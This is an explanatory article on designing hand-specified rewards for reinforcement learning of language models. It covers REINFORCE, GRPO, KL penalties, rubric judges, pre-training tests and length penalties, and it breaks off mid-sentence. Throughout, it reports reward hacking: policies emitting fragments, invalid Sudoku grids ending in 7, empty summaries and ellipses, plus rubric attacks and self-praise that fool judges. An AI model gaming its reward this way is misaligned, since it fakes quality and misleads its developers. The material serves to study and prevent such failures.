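# Hand-specified rewards for training language models: readability, formality, image–caption agreement and other designed signals

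## What a hand-specified reward is and how it trains a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete outputs, a program gives each output a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's probabilities to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward is hand-specified when the designers themselves choose the formula, rule or fixed scoring model that computes it, such as a readability formula or a politeness classifier. The usual alternative is a learned reward model, which developers fit to human or AI preferences between outputs.

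The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. A sample is one complete output that the policy generates for a prompt during training (many papers call this a "rollout"). A scorer is any fixed program or model that computes all or part of a reward.

### Why examples are not enough

Ordinary language-model training has no slot for a score. Pre-training on large text collections and later fine-tuning on chosen examples both maximise the log-probability of text that already exists:

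$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the example text, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. A model that does this perfectly writes like its examples. Designers who want plainer text must find or commission plainer examples, and even then training never scores anything the model itself wrote. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes a related weakness called exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word after a correct human-written beginning, but in use it must continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

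Putting a readability score straight into the training loss fails for a different reason, which is that the score has no gradient to follow. Neural networks learn by following gradients, but a readability formula measures things like syllables and sentence lengths in finished text. A tiny change in $\theta$ either leaves the chosen words as they were or swaps one whole word for another. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that supervised learning is no longer enough once feedback is delayed, sparse or non-differentiable.

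### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of vaccination for a twelve-year-old. The policy generates four samples, and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The training procedure subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for this prompt, from each score to get the sample's advantage. It then makes samples with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

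The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, puts this in a single line. For a sample $y$ with reward $r(y)$ and baseline $b$, the parameters move in the direction

$$(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the sample more probable, and the factor in front sets the size of the step and whether it goes along that direction or against it. Because the reward appears only as a multiplier, it doesn't have to be differentiated, so a regular expression can serve as a scorer just as well as a neural network.

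Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected update. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) proves this: averaged over all possible samples, the baseline contributes $b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, because probabilities sum to one. The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the sample. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. All four vaccination texts have positive rewards, so without a baseline the update would push up the probability of all four, including the worst. Training would favor the better texts only over many steps.

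Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict the baseline $b$. Rennie and colleagues instead used the reward of the output that the policy produces when it always picks the most probable token, so a sample gains probability only if it scores higher than that output. They called this method self-critical sequence training. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced that baseline with the average reward of the other samples for the same input. This avoided generating an extra output per image and raised a Transformer captioning model's score on the CIDEr metric from 126.6 to 129.6. In the vaccination example, Luo's baseline for the best sample is 0.4, the mean of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so its advantage is also 0.4.

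Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a close relative. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group of $G$ samples and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four rewards have mean 0.5. Their squared deviations are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045, so the standard deviation is 0.212. The advantages are therefore about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.245 and changes the nonzero advantages to ±1.22. This is one reason *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate.

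Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 yield exactly the same advantages as the four above, so it can amplify a difference that is only noise in the scorer. When every sample in a group scores the same, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, as *RePO* (2025) points out. If the starting model satisfies a pass-or-fail rule once in a hundred samples, a group of sixteen will contain both a pass and a fail only about 15% of the time. Some developers drop the division, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) do in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They note that with one update per batch, this variant is REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline.

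GRPO also gives every token in a sample the same advantage when the scorer returns one number per output. If a text scores well for its short sentences, training also makes its one clumsy phrase more probable. Only comparison across many samples separates the effect of the phrase from that of the short sentences.

The full GRPO objective, in the simpler form that DeepSeek printed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is

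$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the sample's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes any gain from pushing a good sample's ratio past $1+\varepsilon$, which keeps a single batch from moving the policy too far. Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a second neural network. PPO and GRPO still dominate practice, according to Yang and colleagues. The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

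### What can serve as the score

Hand-specified scorers come in three kinds. The first is a formula that computes a number from countable features of the text. For example, when DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, the company added the share of words in the target language to the reward. The second is a rule that an output passes or fails, such as DeepSeek's requirement that the reasoning appear between designated tags. The third is a fixed model, which designers use to score qualities that nobody can write as a formula. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) used the output of a sentiment classifier to reward continuations of film reviews.

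To train a learned reward model, annotators or another AI model pick the better of two outputs $y_1$ and $y_0$, and the developers fit $r$ so that $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_0))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, matches the probability that $y_1$ is preferred. The model can learn preferences that no one has spelled out, so no one can read off in advance what it will reward. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to train R1 on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale runs.

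For those tasks, DeepSeek instead compared the final answer with the known one or ran generated code against tests. Yang and colleagues classify both answer checks and format rules as rule-based rewards, but they differ considerably for a designer, because a correct answer is very nearly the goal itself, while a low syllable count is only a sign of readable prose. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observe that verifiable rewards sustain much longer training than preference models do. This is not evidence that a readability formula would sustain training for as long.

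The line between hand-specified and learned rewards is blurred. A politeness classifier is trained on human labels, as was the film-review classifier. For these classifiers, people labelled existing texts for one named property, whereas for a learned reward model they label the system's own outputs for overall preference. Some scorers fall in between. DeepSeek's safety scorer learned from 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a scorer for long answers that takes little compute and learned from ratings on a scale of one to five. What to call these scorers is partly convention. Knowing which texts a scorer learned from is more useful, because its scores deserve least trust on text unlike those.

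### Origins in overlap with reference texts

The early rewards were metrics that researchers already used to grade machine output by comparing it with human-written reference texts. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises brevity. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference the output recovers. CIDEr, for image captions, gives extra weight to word sequences that are rare across the dataset. Luo credits Ranzato and colleagues with the first use of REINFORCE to train text generators. Starting from a random policy was hopeless with a vocabulary of some 10,000 words, so they trained by imitation first. They then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence, adding a few more words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01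 to 16.22, and BLEU on German–English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73. But the headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for imitation alone.

Self-critical training made the approach standard in image captioning, where it raised the best CIDEr on the public test server from 104.9 to 114.7. Rennie and colleagues also trained one captioning model on each metric in turn (METEOR is a further overlap measure, which also counts stems and synonyms as matches). With imitation alone the model scored 90.9 on CIDEr, 28.6 on BLEU-4, 52.3 on ROUGE-L and 24.1 on METEOR. The table gives the change from those scores, in points:

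| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric is highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three metrics, whereas training on METEOR lowered them below the scores from imitation training. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), a survey of summarisation, describes a model whose summaries improved on ROUGE but read poorly to human readers. The summaries read better once the training loss combined the reward with imitation.

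By 2022, the open-source library RL4LMs, from Ramamurthy and colleagues, included fifteen metrics and rewards, from BLEU to measures of vocabulary diversity. Overlap rewards have since produced poor results. Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on long free-form answers and had GPT-4 rate the results from one to five. The model averaged 3.59 before this training. Training on ROUGE-L lowered the average to 3.37, and training on BERTScore, which compares word embeddings instead of words, lowered it to 3.49. Training on PrefBERT raised it to 3.98.

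### Reward gaming and the KL penalty

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward without the improvement that the designers wanted it to measure. Rennie and colleagues encountered a simple case with CIDEr, even though the version they used already contained safeguards against gaming. Their first reward did not count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, and the policy received reward for captions that broke off in fragments such as "with a". When they counted the marker as a word, unfinished sentences lost reward and the fragments disappeared.

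The KL penalty is the most common general brake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the cost at each token:

$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

If the policy now gives a token probability 0.9 where the reference model gave it 0.3, the penalty is $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$. The penalty is large for text that the starting model would rarely write, which includes much broken or repetitive text. Ramamurthy and colleagues measured the effect on the film reviews. The starting model scored 0.489 for positive sentiment, with a perplexity of 32.2 (higher perplexity means text that a standard model finds less natural). PPO with the penalty reached 0.605 and 33.5. Without it, sentiment rose to 0.859 and perplexity to 37.6. The penalty kept the text close to ordinary English but reduced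 the gain in reward by about two thirds.

A KL penalty does much less against tricks that the starting model already uses. Suppose one in twenty of the starting model's outputs shows some habit that the scorer overrates. A policy that always shows the habit, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ from the starting model for the whole output. If the objective subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward, and $\beta$ is 0.04, the penalty is 0.12, so the objective still favors any trick that adds more than that to the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on the grades of a judge model, a language model that scores outputs, and left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve performance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in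 *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge overestimates are rare but not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and be no more useful than the starting model. The learned reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the theoretical result is much more favorable.

How well the penalty works also depends on the quality of the reference model. On two tasks where the starting model did badly, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that the penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a fine-tuned model as the reference reduced the problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a setting in which raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it kept the policy close to the starting model's worse behaviour.

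Projects therefore set the penalty differently. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in 2024. For R1 it used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so no fixed anchor limits the total drift over a long run. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects have dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards, because it slows training. They warn that dropping it with reward models or judge models risks reward gaming. The same warning probably applies to a politeness classifier, which, like those models, is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

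## Choosing a kind of reward signal and testing it before training

A designer first chooses what kind of program will compute the reward. It can be a formula or pass-or-fail rule, a fixed model that scores one named property, a learned reward model, or a judge model, which grades outputs according to its prompt, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric.

| Kind of signal | Cost per sample | Transparency | Coverage | Known biases |
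|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or rule | Almost nothing | Anyone can recompute the score by hand | Only what it counts | Ignores everything else in the text |
| Fixed model for one property | One pass through a small model | The property has a name, but single scores are hard to explain | One property | Quirks of its training labels |
| Learned reward model | One pass through a larger model, after a costly collection of comparisons | Low | Broad | Length, formatting, annotators' tastes |
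| Judge model with a rubric | One or more calls to a large model | Anyone can read the criteria, but not how the judge applies them | As broad as the list | Wordiness, flattery, self-praise |

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the biases of learned reward models, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) discusses the biases of judges.

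### The same tasks under different rewards

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat, with different sources of reward. Prompts from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, required the final answer after four hash signs, while prompts from a harder set of mathematics problems required it in a LaTeX box. Three policies trained from Qwen3-8B with learned reward models came to use the box everywhere. Their GSM8K score fell from 32% to zero, but they could still do mathematics, since their scores on the harder set rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%. The reward models did not catch the wrong format, which a one-line rule would have detected.

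With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy reached 92% on GSM8K. It also had the best chat scores, although GPT-5 graded those too. Policies trained on the judge's scores wrote outputs about 30% longer than policies whose reward came partly from rules. Eighty training steps used about 120 million GPT-5 tokens and 288 GPU hours.

RLAR picks a scorer for each prompt. A language model searches a library of scorers, and if none fits, it writes a checking program or downloads a specialised reward model. This took 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the Qwen policy scored 47.2 with RLAR, 45.9 with the GPT-5 judge and 44.4 with scorers matched to each task by hand. With Llama-3.1-8B, RLAR reached 41.7, while the hand-matched scorers reached only 33.6, below the model's starting score of 37.8. Matching the scorer to the task therefore doesn't guarantee a good result,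 though it does remove failures like the one on GSM8K.

### The case for written criteria

Most requests have no answer that a program can check, and a rubric lets designers state what a good response to each one contains. Gunjal and colleagues gave every prompt its own list of criteria, 7.5 on average, and computed the reward as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is its weight: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. One of their prompts is about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Using the right formula and recommending a safe dose are essential, explaining why the first correction is only partial is important, and interpreting one of the blood values is optional. If these were the only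 four criteria, an answer that met just the two essential ones would score 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. With sixteen samples per prompt, checking each criterion separately takes about 120 judgments. In a variant that needs fewer judgments and did slightly better, the judge sees the whole list and gives each answer one mark from 1 to 10.

That variant beat a judge without criteria by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded this comparison, which may have inflated the gain. This concern doesn't apply to the improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

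A further experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer behind it. A policy trained on marks from a judge with neither scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from showing the judge the answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave 32.0%. One generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than prompt-specific criteria. Dropping the importance labels made little difference, giving 38.8% compared with 37.2% for the full design.

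Designers who have preference data but no criteria can extract rules from it. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) does this in three steps. A reasoning model is given 256 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and it explains each preference. It then turns each chain of reasoning into explicit rules. Finally, it merges the duplicates, which leaves 25 rules. One rule is that the assistant should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. During training, a small judge model answers yes or no for each rule, and the share of rules satisfied is rescaled and added to the score of a learned reward model.

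After a correction for length, the resulting policy won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 16.8% for the best policy trained on the learned reward model without the rules. With the rules, one pass over the data took 15 hours instead of 4. The judge's prompt also required every answer to be concise, whatever the rule. When Wang and Xiong removed that requirement, the win rate fell to 16.5%, so most of the gain seems to have depended on one instruction they wrote by hand.

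### The case against

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used. They trained policies on its rubric scores and had three stronger models check which criteria the answers met. As training went on, GPT-4o-mini credited the policies with meeting more criteria, but a growing share of the new credit was false. On medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. In a typical error, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

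A better judge did not solve the second problem, which was in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained under the stronger judge with the model it had started from. The three checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they graded without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the checkers are language models too. But such models tend to favour long answers, which makes their preference for the starting model stronger evidence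 against the trained policy. Rewards from judge models have also ruined image captioners, a case that belongs with rewards for what can be recovered from a caption.

Despite these problems, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric rewards as a standard method for tasks without checkable answers. Its remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either alone. A sensible order of preference is therefore a rule for anything a rule can decide, a fixed model where the goal is one named property, and a judge for the rest, with a reference answer where one exists and criteria that penalise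 errors and padding.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually validate a scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings of existing texts. A scorer can match those ratings almost perfectly and still fail as a reward. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways this happens.

Pang and colleagues studied the first problem, wrong labels, using Sudoku, where a program can check whether an output is right. The policy received the first part of a grid and had to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier was trained on a million labelled grids, of which 500 (0.05%) were invalid but labelled as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other training grid did.

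The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. Soon after reinforcement learning began, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model that imitated the grids labelled as valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

Accuracy is an average over the test texts, so an error on one text in two thousand barely changes it. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest, so a rare kind of text that wrongly earns full reward can come to make up most of the outputs. In this case the test could not have exposed the error anyway, because the held-out labels came from the same faulty data.

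Correct labels can similarly mislead when a harmless feature happens to accompany good text. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese–English translator using a scorer that had learned from experts' marking of translation errors. The experts had reasonably marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, but the policy learned to add ellipses until more than three quarters of its translations contained one. Its BLEU score never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for imitation alone. In another run it inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense, so banning single words is unlikely to help for long.

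The remaining cause is that the policy's outputs move away from the kind of text the scorer was trained on. Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser with a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. No summary in the classifier's training data was shorter than seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries were empty or only one or two tokens long. Summaries that short hardly contradict anything, and the classifier had not been trained to reject them. Similarly, BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, gave very repetitive translations of long passages an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for ordinary ones, and the policy's translations became more repetitive during training.

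A formula has no labels that could be wrong, but the other two causes still apply. Its designers chose the features it counts because those features accompany good writing in ordinary text, and a policy can produce them without writing well.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

It would be useful to know in advance that a reward is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), worked out what this would require. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the average of what the designers really want. The proxy is gameable (they say "hackable") if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

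$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

They proved that if the policy can give its outputs any probabilities, as a language model can, a proxy escapes this only in two trivial cases, when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

Even a proxy that ranks all individual texts correctly can fail this test. Suppose a question has a bad, a fair and a good answer, with true values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that gives the good answer 60% of the time and the bad one 40% averages 0.6 on both measures. A policy that always gives the fair answer averages 0.9 on the proxy but only 0.5 in true value. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward but makes the answers worse on average. To rule this out,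 the proxy would also have to match the relative sizes of the gaps in true value between texts.

The result holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, but for any finite list of policies, some useful proxy that cannot be gamed always exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

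Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as gameable even when training would never reach the policies that game it. They stress that a gameable proxy is far from certain to be gamed. In practice, a designer can assume that any reward simpler than the goal is gameable. The designer still has to find out which bad outputs score well and whether the starting model is likely to produce them.

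### A test to run before training

Four checks cover much of this, and they take an afternoon for a scorer that needs little compute. Suppose the policy answers gardening questions too vaguely. The designers propose rewarding the share of sentences that contain a numeral, because "water every 2 days" is more useful than "water regularly".

**A reward can be tested by scoring good and bad examples written by people.** The bad examples should resemble the good ones in topic and length, so that the scorer cannot separate them by something irrelevant. The result is the share of pairs in which the good example scores higher. Gunjal and colleagues tested their judges this way, pairing medical answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately damaged versions.

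**Score deliberately broken texts.** These should include at least an empty output, a copy of the prompt, one sentence repeated many times, and a text chopped into fragments. For the gardening signal, the first two checks might give this:

| Text | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sow the seeds 1 cm deep. Water every 2 days. Thin the seedlings when their leaves touch. | Good | 0.67 |
| Sow the seeds once the soil is warm. Water when the surface feels dry. | Good | 0 |
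| Plant the seeds at a suitable depth. Water regularly. | Vague | 0 |
| Sow the seeds 40 cm deep. Water every 2 hours. | Harmful | 1 |
| (nothing) | Empty | 0/0 |
| My 3 tomato plants are 20 cm tall. What should I do now? | Copied prompt | 0.5 |
| Water every 2 days. (ten times) | Repeated | 1 |
| Seeds 1 cm. Water 2 days. Gap 30 cm. | Chopped up | 1 |

The good answer scores higher in only one of the four pairs that match a good answer with a vague or harmful one. Three bad texts score higher than the best good one, and the empty output would crash the program or receive whatever default the programmer chose. Guardrails, which are pass-or-fail checks that set the reward to zero when a text fails, can handle empty, copied and repeated text. They cannot distinguish 1 cm from 40 cm, so the designers need to add a signal for correctness or replace the current one.

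A strong language model can write the broken texts for testing a judge model. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model attack rubrics written by other language models. Each question asked for a conclusion that the supplied evidence did not support. One asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence contained no such figure. The rubric gave credit for answering 0.0%, and the attacking model scored 100 out of 100 with that answer, while an honest answer scored 36. Across 150 questions, attacks succeeded against 8–26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On the 45 hardest questions, the rate was at least 36% for every rubric-writing model, but no attack succeeded against rubrics that followed a careful specification of what an honest answer could claim. Designers should read the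 successful attacks themselves, because changing only the checker moved the success rate from 33% to 76% for one set of 45 rubrics and attacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins.

A judge also needs to be compared with stronger judges on outputs from the starting model. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this for medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited a criterion in 4.8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. False credit deserves more attention than overall agreement because a policy can exploit it.

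**Choose between a target value and "more is better".** The scores of the good examples usually settle this. If the best texts have the highest scores, as with the share of software tests that a program passes, the reward can simply be the score. If good texts lie in the middle of the range, rewarding ever higher scores pushes the policy past anything a good writer would do. Suppose twenty answers by experienced gardeners mostly score between 0.3 and 0.6. The designers could then use a target:

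$$r = \max(0,\ 1 - 2\,|s - 0.5|)$$

where $s$ is the share of sentences with a numeral. The repeated, chopped and harmful texts now get 0 and the first good answer still gets 0.67. But the copied prompt, with a share of exactly 0.5, gets the full reward of 1. Any change to the formula therefore calls for another run through the broken texts. A band is often safer than a single point. If every share from 0.3 to 0.6 earns full reward, all the samples for a prompt can reach it, their advantages become zero, and training stops pushing. With a single target, GRPO would keep amplifying meaningless differences close to it.

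The designers draw perhaps 64 samples from the untrained model for each of several prompts, sort each prompt's samples by reward, and read the best few alongside a few from the middle. Training will reinforce the best ones first. A habit that appears in 2% of outputs has a 73% chance of appearing at least once among 64 samples and a better than 99% chance among 256. For the gardening signal, the top samples might well be numbered lists, because every list number counts as a numeral, a problem that none of the broken texts in the table would have revealed.

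Wang and colleagues found some evidence that a policy exploits a quirk sooner when the quirk is more common in good answers relative to bad ones. They added a bonus to a judge's score for a known quirk, such as using certain words or praising one's own answer, and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. They also measured the association between the quirk and good answers over the first 60 training steps, using an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for a favoured format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). Designers can measure the same association in samples from the untrained model. A feature that raises the score and is at least as common in good answers as in bad ones is likely to spread early.

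The self-praise result also shows a limit of the method. That quirk was more common in bad answers, yet the policy still learned it after several hundred steps. A clean set of samples is most informative about the early part of a run, so the rest of the run has to be monitored.

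## Rewards for length, format, language and checkable instructions

A short program can count an output's tokens, find a tag or confirm that a reply has exactly three bullet points, almost without error. Rewards based on these checks therefore avoid the mislabelled examples that spoiled the Sudoku classifier. But they leave most of the text unscored, and the policy can change that text in any way that makes the check easier to pass.

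### Length

Training can favour longer outputs even when nobody explicitly rewards length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett studied policies trained on learned reward models and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer outputs. When they rewarded length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned starting models. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned a bias towards length from the preference data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model for which DeepSeek collected preferred and rejected answers of comparable length. A length-only run costs little, and without one a designer cannot tell how much of an apparent gain in quality comes from extra words.

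Developers of reasoning models more often want to hold length down. These models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens, and the training program cuts off any sample that reaches a maximum. The cut-off sample has no final answer, so it usually gets the reward of a wrong one even if its reasoning was sound. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, puts a ramp in front of this cliff. For an output of $|y|$ tokens, a maximum $L_{\max}$ and a buffer $L_b$, the program adds the following to the reward for correctness:

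$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_b \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_b) - |y|}{L_b} & L_{\max} - L_b < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The ByteDance team trained on mathematics problems with a maximum of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, and gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The total reward then depends on length as follows:

| Length in tokens | Length penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
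|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The bend at 16,384 tokens changes when further reasoning is worthwhile. Suppose another 1,024 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer by $d$. Before the bend, they raise the expected reward by $2d$, because a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one. After the bend, they also incur a penalty of 0.25, so the gain is $2d - 0.25$, which is positive only if $d$ is more than 12.5 percentage points. Training reinforces whichever habit scores better on average, and past the bend that is often to stop and guess.

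On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the team's first GRPO run scored 30. Leaving cut-off samples out of the update raised this to 36, a change to the clipping raised it to 38, and the soft penalty raised it to 41. The team added these changes one after another, so the soft penalty's three-point gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order. *VL Norm* (2025) found the soft penalty less helpful on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. There it produced the shortest outputs of the methods compared, which limited exploration and performance. Leaving out cut-off samples produced the longest outputs, probably because nothing then discouraged length. *ReSPO* (2026) also uses the ramp, starting it at 4,096 tokens and reaching −1 at the response limit.

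Under plain GRPO, such a penalty can train the policy to give shorter wrong answers. Suppose all four samples for a prompt are wrong and run to 16,000, 17,000, 18,000 and 19,000 tokens. Their rewards under the table's settings are −1, −1.15, −1.39 and −1.64. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the shortest sample an advantage of about 1.2. The ByteDance team's full system avoids this because it discards prompts whose samples are all correct or all wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that length penalties under GRPO tend to make accuracy collapse abruptly as outputs get shorter, often early in training. Rewarding shorter wrong answers may contribute to this collapse. One remedy the survey describes, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty only where the policy already answers correctly often enough.

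A designer can also let the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for $n$ tokens" to each mathematics problem, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

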